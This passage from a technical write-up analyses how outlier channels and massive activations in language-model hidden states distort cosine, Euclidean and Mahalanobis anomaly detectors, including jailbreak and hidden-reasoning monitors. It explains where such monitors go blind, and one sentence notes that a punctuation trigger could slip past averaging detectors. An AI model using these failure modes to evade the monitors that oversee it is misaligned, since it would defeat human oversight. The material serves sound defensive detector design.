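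In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single channel supplied about 99 percent or more of the average similarity. In the final layer, the top channel had a mean of 180, while the other channels averaged −0.084. Removing five channels brought the average cosine similarity to 0.25 or below in every layer of every model. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) independently reports that clipping the outlier channels in BERT and RoBERTa also made random words less similar.

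GPT-2 shows why testing one channel at a time can mislead. In layer 11 its three largest channels have nearly equal shares. Removing one barely matters, probably because the others rise and fall with it, but removing three changes most of the picture. (The published figures for three and five channels are identical in every transformer layer, which looks like a slip, so the last column may really refer to five.)

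A low $r^2$ can have different causes. Removing the constant channel in the example above gives an $r^2$ of about 0.5 because the cosine then measures angle instead of distance. RoBERTa's 0.566 is therefore ambiguous. A few extreme pairs can also drive $r^2$ towards zero. In the toy model, only 1.6 percent of pairs contain exactly one rare token, yet removing the odd channel gives an $r^2$ below 0.001 for Euclidean distance, while the other 98 percent of distances hardly change. The near-zero values in real models therefore do not by themselves prove that most pairs change their order.

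Cosine similarities show the link between these channels and token position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, while pairs from other positions averaged 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

### The same test for Euclidean distance

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the removal test with Euclidean distance, removing the channels with the largest variance. Only the GPT-2 and BERT figures are usable, because the published Euclidean figures for XLNet and RoBERTa match the cosine figures to three decimals in all 13 layers, which is almost certainly a copying error. The unusable figures include the most extreme reported result, for XLNet, where removing one channel left almost nothing of the original pattern.

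Those figures fit the derivation well. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing three channels left an $r^2$ of 0.002 for Euclidean distance but 0.490 for cosine, as expected if the channels have large spikes. By layer 11 the Euclidean value was back at 0.974. In BERT's last layer, removing one channel left 0.990 for Euclidean distance and only 0.213 for cosine. That pattern suggests a channel with a large mean and modest variance, because Euclidean distance cancels the mean and cosine similarity does not. A result for one score in one layer may therefore not hold for the other score or the next layer.

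### Whether the model uses these channels

If the dominant channels also dominated the model's behaviour, a score that depended on them might still summarise that behaviour well. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one channel at a time to zero in the last four layers and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over 10,000 predictions.

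Zeroing a rogue channel often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but a channel's effect on predictions did not correspond to its effect on cosine similarity. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the channels that dominate the similarity barely changed predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

In the experiment, the researchers zeroed each channel through the learned weights of layer normalization, which the model applies after computing the scale. In GPT-2, a channel removed this way still helps set the scale for all the others, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* finds that rogue channels dominate that scale. The channel's remaining effect on the scale may partly explain why zeroing massive activations in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B did so much more damage. *Outlier Dimensions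 Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) also disputes the claim that outlier dimensions contribute little to a model's decisions.

Even if the model needs these channels, it also uses hundreds of others that barely affect a raw distance, and that is enough to distort a detector's scores.

### The gain from standardization

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the outliers obscured useful information by comparing cosine similarities with human judgements of word similarity. They used four published sets of judgements, covering 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs. Since a transformer gives a word a different vector in each sentence, they averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences.

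They then standardized every channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This improved agreement with the human ratings in nearly every layer of every model, except for BERT's early layers. The last layers had seemed to lose information about word meaning, but after standardization they did about as well as the middle layers or better, so the information was still there. Subtracting the mean without rescaling also helped in most cases, but it did little for the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue channels have very large variances. This again fits the derivation, since centring removes the effect of a large mean but leaves the variance unchanged.

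The experiment measures word similarity, not anomaly detection, and averaging over hundreds of sentences removes much of the variation a detector must handle. It still shows that a few channels can hide information contained in many others.

Standardization turns Euclidean distance into the diagonal Mahalanobis distance. It also moves the trusted mean to the zero vector, which has no direction, so the cosine score against the mean is undefined. A cosine detector has to compare each new input with individual trusted examples instead.

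### Why cosine distance worked well in LLaMA

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) seem to contradict all this. They tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on texts unlike the trusted ones and found that a plain cosine detector was among the best performers. They attributed this to large language models having isotropic hidden states, unlike the BERT family.

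Cosine distance on LLaMA-7B separated newsgroup posts, the trusted data, from anomalous texts in other datasets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. A harder test used banking requests to a virtual assistant, with half the request types as trusted data and the other half as anomalies. LLaMA-7B reached 0.891 on this test, and LLaMA-65B reached 0.956.

Liu and colleagues measured isotropy as the average cosine similarity between sentences, using the last token in the last layer. On three sets of assistant requests, LLaMA-7B averaged between 0.47 and 0.55, and RoBERTa-large averaged 0.999. LLaMA-7B's average is much lower but still far from isotropic, since random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would average 0, with individual pairs rarely beyond 0.05 either way. An average near 0.5 can also come mostly from one channel. In the Wikipedia experiment, BERT's layer 11 averaged 0.506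 and a single channel supplied 88 percent of it, although that experiment compared random tokens rather than the final tokens of sentences.

Detection can also work well when embeddings are anisotropic. On the newsgroup task, RoBERTa-large reached the same AUROC of 0.998 with cosine distance and no fine-tuning, despite its average similarity of 0.999 on the assistant requests. The formula for a constant channel suggests this is possible because a component that all texts share raises every similarity by about the same amount, and AUROC depends only on the order of the similarities.

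RoBERTa-large scored 0.919 on sentiment data, against 0.990 for LLaMA-7B, and anisotropy may account for some of that difference. On the banking task, after fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large scored 0.793 with cosine distance and LLaMA-7B scored 0.964. With Mahalanobis distance, which removes the shared direction, the scores were still 0.821 and 0.958. The weakness of cosine similarity in an anisotropic space therefore can't explain most of the gap, which most likely comes from how well the two models separate the request types.

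Cosine distance also did not clearly beat Mahalanobis distance in LLaMA. Without fine-tuning, the two were within about 0.02 of each other in every test. Cosine distance had its big advantage with only one example per class, scoring 0.991 on newsgroups while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5. One example is too few to estimate a covariance, regardless of the shape of the space.

The detector also avoided the largest outliers because of the token and layer it used. In Llama-2-7B, a score on the last token usually misses the massive activations, which *House of Cards* (2024) also locates on the first token or delimiter, and the model has cancelled them by the last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel sampled tokens from every position, including the first, so both sets of results can be right. The LLaMA figures are good evidence for cosine distance on the last token of the last layer, but weak evidence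 for an average over all tokens in a middle layer.

Later measurements do not support the claim that large language models are generally isotropic. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found average similarities of around 0.2 for Llama and Mistral models but around 0.8 for Pythia. These averages changed little from layer to layer. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that neither BERT nor Llama gives isotropic word representations. In most of its Llama models, similarity jumped in the second layer, fell, and rose again towards the last layers. In the others, it jumped and fell without the later rise.

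### Concentrated variance predicts when cosine fails

The channel's share of the variance is a better warning sign than average cosine similarity. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs. One geometric measure in the study, "rogue-dimension dominance", is the most variable channel's share of total variance, the same quantity as $\text{share}_j$ above. Parupudi classed a model as crowded if this share exceeded 0.01.

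On the ten models below that limit, no alternative beat cosine similarity by a useful margin. On the nine models above it, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with human labels by 0.055 on average, from a base of 0.324. The best measures compared the order of the channel values or added up absolute differences, both of which limit the influence of one huge value. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine, so switching between the two does not solve the problem.

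Across the 19 models, the gain tended to be larger when the dominant channel's share was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Parupudi then removed the ten directions of largest variance from each model. In the crowded models, the average cosine result rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10 percent. This is fairly strong evidence that the concentrated directions cause the problem, although removing them also removes any other information they carry. In the well-spread models, removing the ten largest-variance directions made cosine slightly worse.

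| Model | Average cosine | Largest channel's share of variance | Class |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | crowded |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | crowded |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% | crowded |
| multilingual-E5-large | 0.707 | 0.2% | well spread |

An average similarity near 0.5 doesn't show whether LLaMA-7B is safe for cosine distance. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B have averages close to LLaMA-7B's, also measured on the last token, and both are crowded. The multilingual E5 model has a higher average and is well spread. The channel variances can be computed from the same recorded hidden states, so there is no need to rely on the average.

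Correcting the average similarity alone would not help a detector. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) rescale cosine similarities so that the similarity of random items becomes the new lower bound, and they note that this does not directly address rogue dimensions. If the whole space shares one bound, rescaling makes scores easier to read but does not change their order, so AUROC stays the same.

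Parupudi tested sentence similarity on short, mostly English texts, so the limit of 0.01 may not carry over to anomaly detection. That limit is also lenient. The top channel of Mistral-7B holds only 3.2 percent of the variance, yet the study estimates that the model's sentence vectors effectively use only about 16 of 4,096 dimensions. Most of that concentration must lie in directions that combine many correlated channels, and dividing each channel by its standard deviation does not remove those correlations.

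## Why Mahalanobis distance corrects scale but can still fail

Full Mahalanobis distance also removes the correlations between channels, and in its exact form no channel can distort it merely by being large. But anyone building a detector has to estimate the covariance matrix from limited data and invert it in finite precision, often after pooling tokens that behave very differently. Outliers can distort the result at each of these steps.

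### Rescaling does not change the exact score

Suppose the builder replaces every hidden state $x$ by $x' = Ax + b$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $b$ any vector, and then refits the detector. The mean of the trusted data becomes $\mu' = A\mu + b$ and their covariance becomes $\Sigma' = A\Sigma A^{\top}$. The new squared distance is

$$(x'-\mu')^{\top}\Sigma'^{-1}(x'-\mu') = (x-\mu)^{\top}A^{\top}(A^{\top})^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A\,(x-\mu) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

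because every $A$ cancels against its own inverse. Multiplying one channel by 1,000 is a transformation of this kind, and so is standardization. Neither changes the score of any input. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, spell out the practical consequence: rotating, shifting or rescaling the data has no effect on which points stand out.

Rescaling each channel separately leaves diagonal Mahalanobis distance unchanged, but a rotation that mixes channels changes it. The proof of this invariance does not cover length normalization, because normalization divides each hidden state by a different number.

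Mahalanobis distance helps in a variant of the toy model where the odd channel has a standard deviation of 1,000 on every token instead of a rare spike. That channel contributes 99.6 percent of the expected squared Euclidean distance but only 1 part in 4,096 of the squared Mahalanobis distance. An anomaly that shifts each of the other 4,095 channels by half a standard deviation adds about 1,024 to either squared distance. This is too small to detect in the squared Euclidean distance, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4 million on normal tokens. But it is about 11 times the standard deviation of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is about 91.

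A builder can test the detector by comparing scores computed from raw hidden states with scores computed after standardization. By the proof, the two should match. If they differ, the cause is something the proof doesn't cover, such as shrinkage, discarded components or rounding.

### The comparison with Euclidean distance in fine-tuned models

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, studied requests to virtual assistants. They fine-tuned language models to sort requests into known types, and then scored each new request by its squared distance from the nearest type:

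$$D(x) = \min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of type $c$ and all types share one covariance matrix. On a dataset with 150 request types, RoBERTa with this score reached an AUROC of 0.984 at spotting unsupported requests, against 0.971 for a score based on the classifier's own confidence. Every version of Mahalanobis distance in the study beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin.

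Outlier channels are probably not the main reason for the gap, although the proof gives reason to expect such a result if some channels were much larger than others. The means of the 150 types were nearly orthogonal, and their pairwise cosine similarities averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.08. A single dominant channel would have pushed those similarities towards 1 or −1. Fine-tuning had apparently reshaped the space before the distances were measured.

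Low-variance directions explain the gap better. When Podolskiy and colleagues split the distance into principal components (the uncorrelated directions $u_i$ from the eigenvalue formula, sorted by variance), normal requests stayed close to a subspace with about as many dimensions as there were request types. Unsupported requests had unusually large terms beyond the 150th component. Mahalanobis distance weights those directions heavily, while they contribute little to Euclidean distance. The pattern did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or in a convolutional text model.

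Correlations between channels, the researchers' own explanation, may also have contributed. They did not test diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which would have separated the effect of channel scale from that of correlation. Measuring from each type's own mean matters less, since a version with one overall mean did about as well. Mahalanobis distance did worse than classifier confidence with the convolutional model on a smaller dataset, averaging an AUROC of 0.871 against 0.937.

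### Rare spikes inflate the variance

In the original toy model, where the odd channel jumps to 1,000 on one token in 128, Mahalanobis distance corrects most of the distortion. The spike raises the channel's variance to about 7,750, so it adds only about 127 to the rare token's squared distance, compared with 984,000 for Euclidean distance. The half-standard-deviation anomaly raises the squared distance of an ordinary token from about 4,095 to 5,119, and that of a rare token from about 4,222 to 5,246. The detector can now detect the anomaly on both kinds of token, even at the low false alarm rates where the Euclidean detector missed it.

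The inflated variance makes the detector less sensitive to shifts in the outlier channel itself. On ordinary tokens, the channel's standard deviation is 1, so a shift of 10 would add about 100 to the squared distance if the detector were fitted on those tokens alone. With the inflated variance, a downward shift of 10 adds only 0.03. An upward shift of 10 lowers the squared distance by 0.007, because the spikes raise the channel's mean to 7.8.

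Statisticians call this masking, which *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) describes as some outliers concealing others. Hubert and colleagues illustrate it with 13 chemical measurements on 59 Italian wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the wines, while a version that limits the influence of extreme points found seven that clearly stood out. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, use a similar correction to detect three dinosaurs in a dataset of animals. In a transformer, the spikes are normal behavior, but they conceal anomalies in the same channel on other tokens.

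Making the spike bigger does not make it more visible. If a share $p$ of tokens carries the spike, its contribution to their squared distance approaches

$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

as the spike grows, because the variance grows along with the squared deviation. For $p = 1/128$ the limit is 127, whether the spike is 1,000 or 1,000,000. The same formula caps a single corrupted example among 200 trusted ones at a squared distance of about 199. A builder who finds no extreme distances in the trusted data therefore can't conclude that the data are clean.

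Full and diagonal distances differ when several channels spike on the same tokens, as channels 1415 and 2533 do in LLaMA2-7B. In a toy model with two such channels, the diagonal distance counts the spike twice and adds about 254. The full distance adds 127, because the two channels are almost perfectly correlated and it counts their common movement once. The full distance is also more sensitive to a shift in just one of the channels. If both spikes are always exactly 1,000, a shift of 10 in one channel breaks the correlation and adds about 50 to the full distance, but changes the diagonal distance by a few hundredths at most. Real spikes vary in size, so the full distance would be less sensitive to such a shift than in this example.

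A detector's builder can recognize variance inflation by comparing a channel's standard deviation over all tokens with its standard deviation after excluding the tokens that spike. In the toy model these are 88 and 1. The builder can also add ten of the smaller standard deviations to that channel in some held-out vectors. If the scores hardly change, the detector is insensitive to shifts of that size in that channel. Robust covariance estimators would restore sensitivity, but used alone they would also give every spiking token a squared distance of about a million.

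### One covariance matrix for several kinds of token

Spiking tokens cause a second problem, even if anomalies in the outlier channel don't matter. These tokens form a cluster separate from the other tokens, and a single mean and covariance matrix describe two separate clusters poorly, though they describe a Gaussian cloud well.

In the toy model, the odd channel must contribute 1 to the squared distance on average, but no token contributes close to that amount. Ordinary tokens contribute 0.008 on average and rare tokens 127. A token with the value 500 in that channel, which never occurs in the trusted data, would add about 31, so the detector would rate it as more normal than a genuine rare token. With a separate fit for each kind of token, it would add about 250,000.

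Real massive activations resemble this case. Shi and colleagues found that after the amplification, the first token's representations become highly consistent across inputs and collapse into a low-dimensional subspace. First tokens then form a tight cluster far from the other tokens, so a pooled covariance matrix greatly overestimates the variation within that cluster.

This failure shows up as uneven false alarm rates. When the builder sets the toy detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of all normal tokens, the detector flags 0.9 percent of the ordinary ones and about 16 percent of the rare ones. The overall rate hides this difference, so the builder has to measure false alarms separately by token type and position. Taking the threshold from a theoretical distribution makes the problem worse because the formula assumes a single Gaussian. Hubert and colleagues note that the usual theoretical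 cutoff often flags too many points even in conventional datasets.

### Shrinkage towards an inflated average

With 200 trusted examples and 4,096 channels, the covariance matrix has at most 199 directions with any variance, so it has no inverse. The common remedy is to mix it with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I.$$

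The trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the channel variances, so $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is their average. The Ledoit-Wolf method computes $\alpha$ from the data, while other methods fix it in advance. For example, a detector described in *ScientistTwo* (2026), a paper on autonomous AI research, uses this formula with $\alpha = 0.01$.

Correcting the covariance estimate is essential when data are scarce. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that shrinkage gave the best results with five or ten examples per request type. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) measured how much worse their classifier for harmful prompts performs without such a correction. The classifier projects the last token's hidden state onto one learned direction per layer. Computing that direction requires an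 inverse covariance matrix, as Mahalanobis distance does, although the resulting score is not a distance.

| Method for Llama-3.1-8B | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Inverse without regularization | 61.3 |
| Random directions | 77.2 |
| Diagonal covariance | 85.2 |
| Difference of class means, no covariance | 85.8 |
| Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage | 86.3 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better. The unregularized inverse scored far lower than random directions, while ignoring the covariance lowered F1 by only half a point.

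An outlier channel turns this remedy into a problem, because it inflates the average variance. In the variant of the toy model with an always-active channel, one variance is 1,000,000 and the other 4,095 are 1, so the average is about 245. Shrinkage of 1 percent replaces each ordinary variance of 1 by

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 245 \approx 3.4,$$

and cuts that channel's contribution to 29 percent of its proper value. The large channel keeps its full weight.

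This loss of weight matters for detection because ordinary channels in a real model differ in variance, and those with the lowest variance lose the most. If their variances were equal, they would all lose weight equally and the order of the scores would barely change. Suppose that 100 of the ordinary channels have a variance of 0.01, and that an anomaly shifts each of them by two of its own standard deviations. The exact squared distance rises by 400, which is 4.4 times the standard deviation of normal scores. After 1 percent shrinkage it rises by only 1.6, or 0.06 times the standard deviation, which is too little to detect.

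Standardizing before shrinkage prevents this. Every variance is then 1, as is the average, so shrinkage leaves the variances unchanged and multiplies every correlation by $1-\alpha$. In the toy model, whose channels are independent, shrinkage then doesn't change the score at all. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the score becomes a rescaled Euclidean distance on raw hidden states, but the diagonal Mahalanobis distance on standardized ones. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the safer order, though on only six features, which it standardizes before applying Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage towards the identity.

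Standardization does not correct for variance inflated by rare spikes. It gives the spiking channel an overall standard deviation of 1, but shrinks the range of its values on ordinary tokens by a factor of about 88.

Another option is to add to each variance a small fixed number, known as a ridge, that an outlier channel cannot inflate. Mohammad and Bayazıt found a ridge of 0.01 almost as good as Ledoit-Wolf with all their data, at 86.0 against 86.3. With 100 training examples the ridge was better, at 81.7 against 79.6, although they state the opposite in the text of their paper. Ledoit-Wolf's $\alpha$ is usually larger when data are scarce, so an inflated average may partly explain this result, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. A drawback of a fixed ridge is that its effect depends on the units of the hidden states.

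An average channel variance far above the median is a sign that a model is at risk, and so are low scores on held-out normal data. The toy variant shows both. Its average channel variance is 245 and its median is 1, and the mean squared distance of held-out normal data falls from 4,096 to about 1,190.

### Keeping only the top principal components

Discarding the directions with the least variance can also avoid inverting a near-singular matrix. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, computes Mahalanobis distances in the space of the leading principal components, where it also applies shrinkage.

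Outliers interfere with the choice of components because components are chosen for their large variance. With the always-active channel, a rule that keeps enough components to explain 99 percent of the variance keeps only the outlier channel. The detector then ignores the 4,095 channels in which the anomaly occurs, and its AUROC is 0.5.

In the rare-spike case, keeping the top 100 components retains the spiking channel and 99 ordinary directions. The table shows how much the squared distance rises, measured in standard deviations of ordinary tokens' scores.

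| | All components | Top 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rare token, normal text | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Ordinary token, half-standard-deviation anomaly | 11.3 | 1.8 |

Truncation has brought back the Euclidean failure: at a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the detector misses the anomaly on ordinary tokens.

Massive activations produce this concentration in real models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that when the BOS token's hidden state has a large enough norm, a single direction accounts for nearly all the squared magnitude of a text's hidden states. The theorem applies to hidden states before the mean is subtracted. But subtracting a mean taken over many tokens removes little of a rare spike, so the leading principal component still tends to point towards it.

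The discarded directions may also contain the anomaly signal. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, split the distance by component and concluded that low-variance directions contain information critical for detecting anomalies, even if it is of little use for classification. The first nine components explained about 70 percent of the variance in their data. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) keeps only the components with the smallest variance, on the grounds that defects in images are subtle.

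The most useful components vary by model and are not always the low-variance ones. Janiak and colleagues recomputed their scores for several image models using only the first or only the last components. One model got its best results mainly from the low-variance components, some needed only a few leading components, and others needed most of the spectrum. A fixed number of components is therefore hard to justify without testing it on the model in use.

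The clearest warning is when only a handful of components out of thousands are enough to reach the variance target. The builder should then check how much weight the known outlier channels have in each one. Standardizing before the decomposition keeps a single large channel from dominating a component because of its scale alone, but a group of strongly correlated channels can still dominate one.

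### Too few examples and too few digits

Estimation error can make a covariance matrix nearly singular even without outliers. With too few examples, some directions show almost no variance by chance, and Mahalanobis distance then gives them very large weights. Hubert and colleagues call the fall of the smallest variance towards zero "implosion". They use "explosion" for the largest variance growing without limit, which a rare spike causes.

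For Gaussian data with $n$ independent examples, where $n$ is well above $d$, the mean squared distance of new normal inputs is roughly

$$d\cdot\frac{n}{n-d},$$

while the examples used for fitting average about $d$. With 8,192 examples and 4,096 channels, new inputs average twice as much as old ones. With five examples per channel, the minimum that Hubert and colleagues recommend for their robust estimator, they still average 25 percent more. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so 8,192 tokens are worth fewer than 8,192 independent examples.

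A detector in this state raises alarms on nearly everything. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) reports this "alert everything" behaviour and traces it to poorly conditioned covariance estimates in which low-variance directions dominate. Shrinkage reduced the excess alerts for a detector trained on one speech dataset, but alert rates stayed high for detectors trained on another, which the study attributes to genuinely unfamiliar data. Frequent alarms can therefore come from either a bad covariance matrix or unfamiliar data. Held-out examples from the same source as the trusted data can distinguish the two, because a sound detector should score them about as low as the examples used for fitting.

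Rounding produces similar errors, and large channels make them worse. Standard routines for finding eigenvalues in 32-bit arithmetic make errors of around 0.00000006 times the largest eigenvalue. This is harmless if the largest eigenvalue is 10, but if it is 1,000,000, the error is about 0.06, and a true variance of 0.01 can be computed as zero or negative. Standardization avoids this problem in the toy model by removing the oversized eigenvalue. It can therefore change the computed score greatly, even though it leaves the exact score unchanged.

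Rounding can make the variance wrong when it is first computed. A common shortcut takes the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For a channel with mean 3,000 and variance 1, this subtracts 9,000,000 from 9,000,001. Near 9,000,000, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1 apart, so the result has no reliable digits. Subtracting the mean first and summing the squares in 64-bit arithmetic avoids this.

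Some of the rounding happens inside the model. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values near 1,000 are 4 apart. If a channel has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly every value rounds to exactly 1,000. About one normal token in 16,000 rounds to 996 or 1,004 instead, which adds roughly 16,000 to its squared distance, four times the normal total. If every trusted token rounds to 1,000, the channel's variance is zero and the covariance matrix cannot be inverted. Saving the hidden states in a more precise format afterwards does not recover the lost digits.

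Negative eigenvalues, negative squared distances and scores that jump in steps suggest rounding error. You can confirm this by rerunning the model on a few hundred texts in 32-bit precision, refitting in 64-bit with the same shrinkage, and comparing the scores. The condition number (the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest) helps find the source. If it drops sharply after standardization, differences in channel scale were the cause. If it stays high, the cause is more likely strong correlation or too little data.

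## Choosing tokens, pooling and layers

A massive activation can't distort a score if the detector's input excludes the token that carries it. The builder should therefore choose the tokens and the layer before correcting any channels. This choice helps less with channels that are large on most tokens, which usually need the corrections covered in the next section.

### Which tokens to score

| Choice | Do massive activations enter the score? | Main weakness |
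|---|---|---|
| Last token | Only if the last token carries one | Misses anomalies that leave no trace there |
| Mean over all tokens | Yes, divided by the text's length | Score varies with length |
| Mean without the outlier tokens | Only if the exclusion list has gaps | Misses anomalies on excluded tokens |
| One score per token, with separate statistics for each token type | Yes, but only compared with tokens of the same type | Needs enough examples of each type |

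The last token is a good default because the model predicts the next word from it, so its hidden state has to draw on the rest of the text. But the last token can carry a massive activation. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period of a text does, and in a one-sentence prompt such as "Write a poem about rain." that period is also the last token. The detector could then score this prompt as very different from a two-sentence prompt. Many chat formats avoid this by ending every prompt with the same marker, though the builder should still check the marker's activations.

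Which tokens to exclude depends on the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only on the first token in GPT-2. In a group of models that includes LLaMA2-70B and Phi-2, they also found them on commas and on words such as "from". In LLaMA2-70B, numbers such as "2" carry them only in certain contexts, such as dates, so a list of token types can be incomplete. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports massive activations at positions 0, 20 and 21 in a language model adapted for speech recognition, so excluding only the first token would not be enough there.

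The list also depends on the input format. According to *House of Cards*, Mistral-7B has its massive activation on the first period when the input lacks a BOS token. Adding a BOS token moves the massive activation from the period to that token.

A builder can instead exclude any token whose value in a known outlier channel exceeds a limit. This removes the dates, but it also removes tokens where an anomalous input has caused an unusual spike. To guard against missing those inputs, the builder can count the excluded tokens and raise an alarm when the count is abnormal.

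A detector that scores each token separately does not have to exclude any tokens. It can fit one mean and covariance for first tokens, another for delimiters with massive activations and a third for the rest, then standardize the scores within each group. Because 200 trusted texts supply only 200 first tokens, that group needs a diagonal or strongly shrunk covariance.

A detector that scores each token must combine those scores into one score per text. Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If each normal token has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a normal 20-token text has an 18 percent chance of a false alarm, and a 200-token text has an 87 percent chance.

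### The cost of exclusion

An anomaly that appears only on excluded tokens becomes invisible to the detector. How much this matters depends on the token.

Excluding a fixed first token loses no information in a model that reads from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every input begins with the same BOS token, then at each layer its hidden state is the same for every input. The hidden states of a fixed system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, are also the same for every input, so the whole prompt can be excluded without losing information. In LLaMA2-7B, excluding it also removes all the usual massive activations, provided the prompt contains a period or newline.

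When inputs don't begin with a fixed token, the first hidden state depends only on which token comes first. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, even this information largely fades once the massive activation appears.

Dropping periods and newlines loses more information because they can attend to the text before them. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models store constants on these tokens because the tokens carry little meaning. If so, the loss would be small, but they did not test this for anomaly detection. An attacker could also use punctuation as a trigger. To change the model's answer, the trigger has to affect the last token, from which the model predicts, so that token may reveal the trigger at a later layer. A detector that reads an earlier layer or averages over hundreds of tokens could still miss it.

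### How averaging makes the score depend on length

Suppose one token in each text has a value of 1,000 in some channel and the other tokens average zero there. In a 20-token text, this token contributes 1,000/20 = 50 to the channel's mean. In a 200-token text it contributes 5. More generally, if the spike has value $s$, the other tokens average $m$ and the text has $T$ tokens, the channel's mean is

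$$\bar{h} = m + \frac{s-m}{T}.$$

The pooled value therefore depends on the length of the text even when the spike is identical in every text.

In the toy model, suppose every trusted text has 200 tokens, with the spike of 1,000 on the first, so the trusted mean in the spiking channel is 5. The table gives the average score (squared Euclidean distance) for normal texts of various lengths.

| Tokens | Spike's contribution to the mean | Squared distance from the spiking channel | From the other 4,095 channels | Total |
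|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 50 | 2,025 | 205 | 2,230 |
| 50 | 20 | 225 | 82 | 307 |
| 200 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 22 |

An anomaly that shifts the ordinary channels by half a standard deviation on every token adds about 1,024 to the score, regardless of text length. A 200-token anomalous text therefore scores about 1,044, less than half the score of a normal 20-token text. Excluding the first token lowers the normal text's score to about 216, and the detector then separates the two easily.

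The remaining 216 comes from a second effect of length. Averaging fewer tokens leaves more noise, so short texts lie farther from the trusted mean even without a spike. Mahalanobis distance magnifies both effects when the trusted texts have similar lengths. If the spike varies by 5.5 percent, as in LLaMA2-7B, a normal 20-token text has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 66,000, compared with 4,096 for a normal 200-token text. About 25,000 of the 66,000 comes from the spiking channel and 41,000 from the extra noise, so excluding the first token removes less than half of the squared distance.

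The noise effect is probably weaker in real texts because their tokens are not independent. Using trusted texts that cover the lengths expected in deployment reduces both effects. Averaging the same number of tokens from every text makes the noise more comparable across texts.

### Regressing scores on length

To detect a length effect, the builder can score normal texts that played no part in fitting the detector and regress the scores on length. A straight line in $T$ can miss the effect, because texts both shorter and longer than usual can lie far from the trusted mean. In the toy model, the average squared Euclidean distance follows

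$$S = a + \frac{b}{T} + \frac{c}{T^2},$$

where $c$ is close to the square of the spike, or 1,000,000. Excluding the spiking token brings $c$ close to zero, while the effect of noise remains in $b$. Real data won't fit the formula this neatly, but a large drop in the length effect after exclusion points to the spike as the cause. Regressing the outlier channel's pooled value on $1/T$ is more direct still, because the slope estimates $s-m$.

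Long texts may also differ from short ones in topic or style. To rule this out, the builder can cut the same 200-token text to 100, 50 and 20 tokens and score each version. In a left-to-right model, cutting the end doesn't change the hidden states of the remaining tokens, so the spike stays the same and only its weight in the average changes.

If the length effect persists, the builder can fit a regression of score on length and subtract the predicted score from each text's actual score. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) does this for a model's output uncertainty, using a linear regression on output length. For an anomaly detector, the regression should be fitted only to normal texts, because otherwise some of the anomaly's effect could be removed along with the effect of length. The correction adjusts the average score at each length but not the spread, and it is unreliable for lengths outside the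 range of the normal texts.

### AdaptiveGuard, a detector that averages tokens

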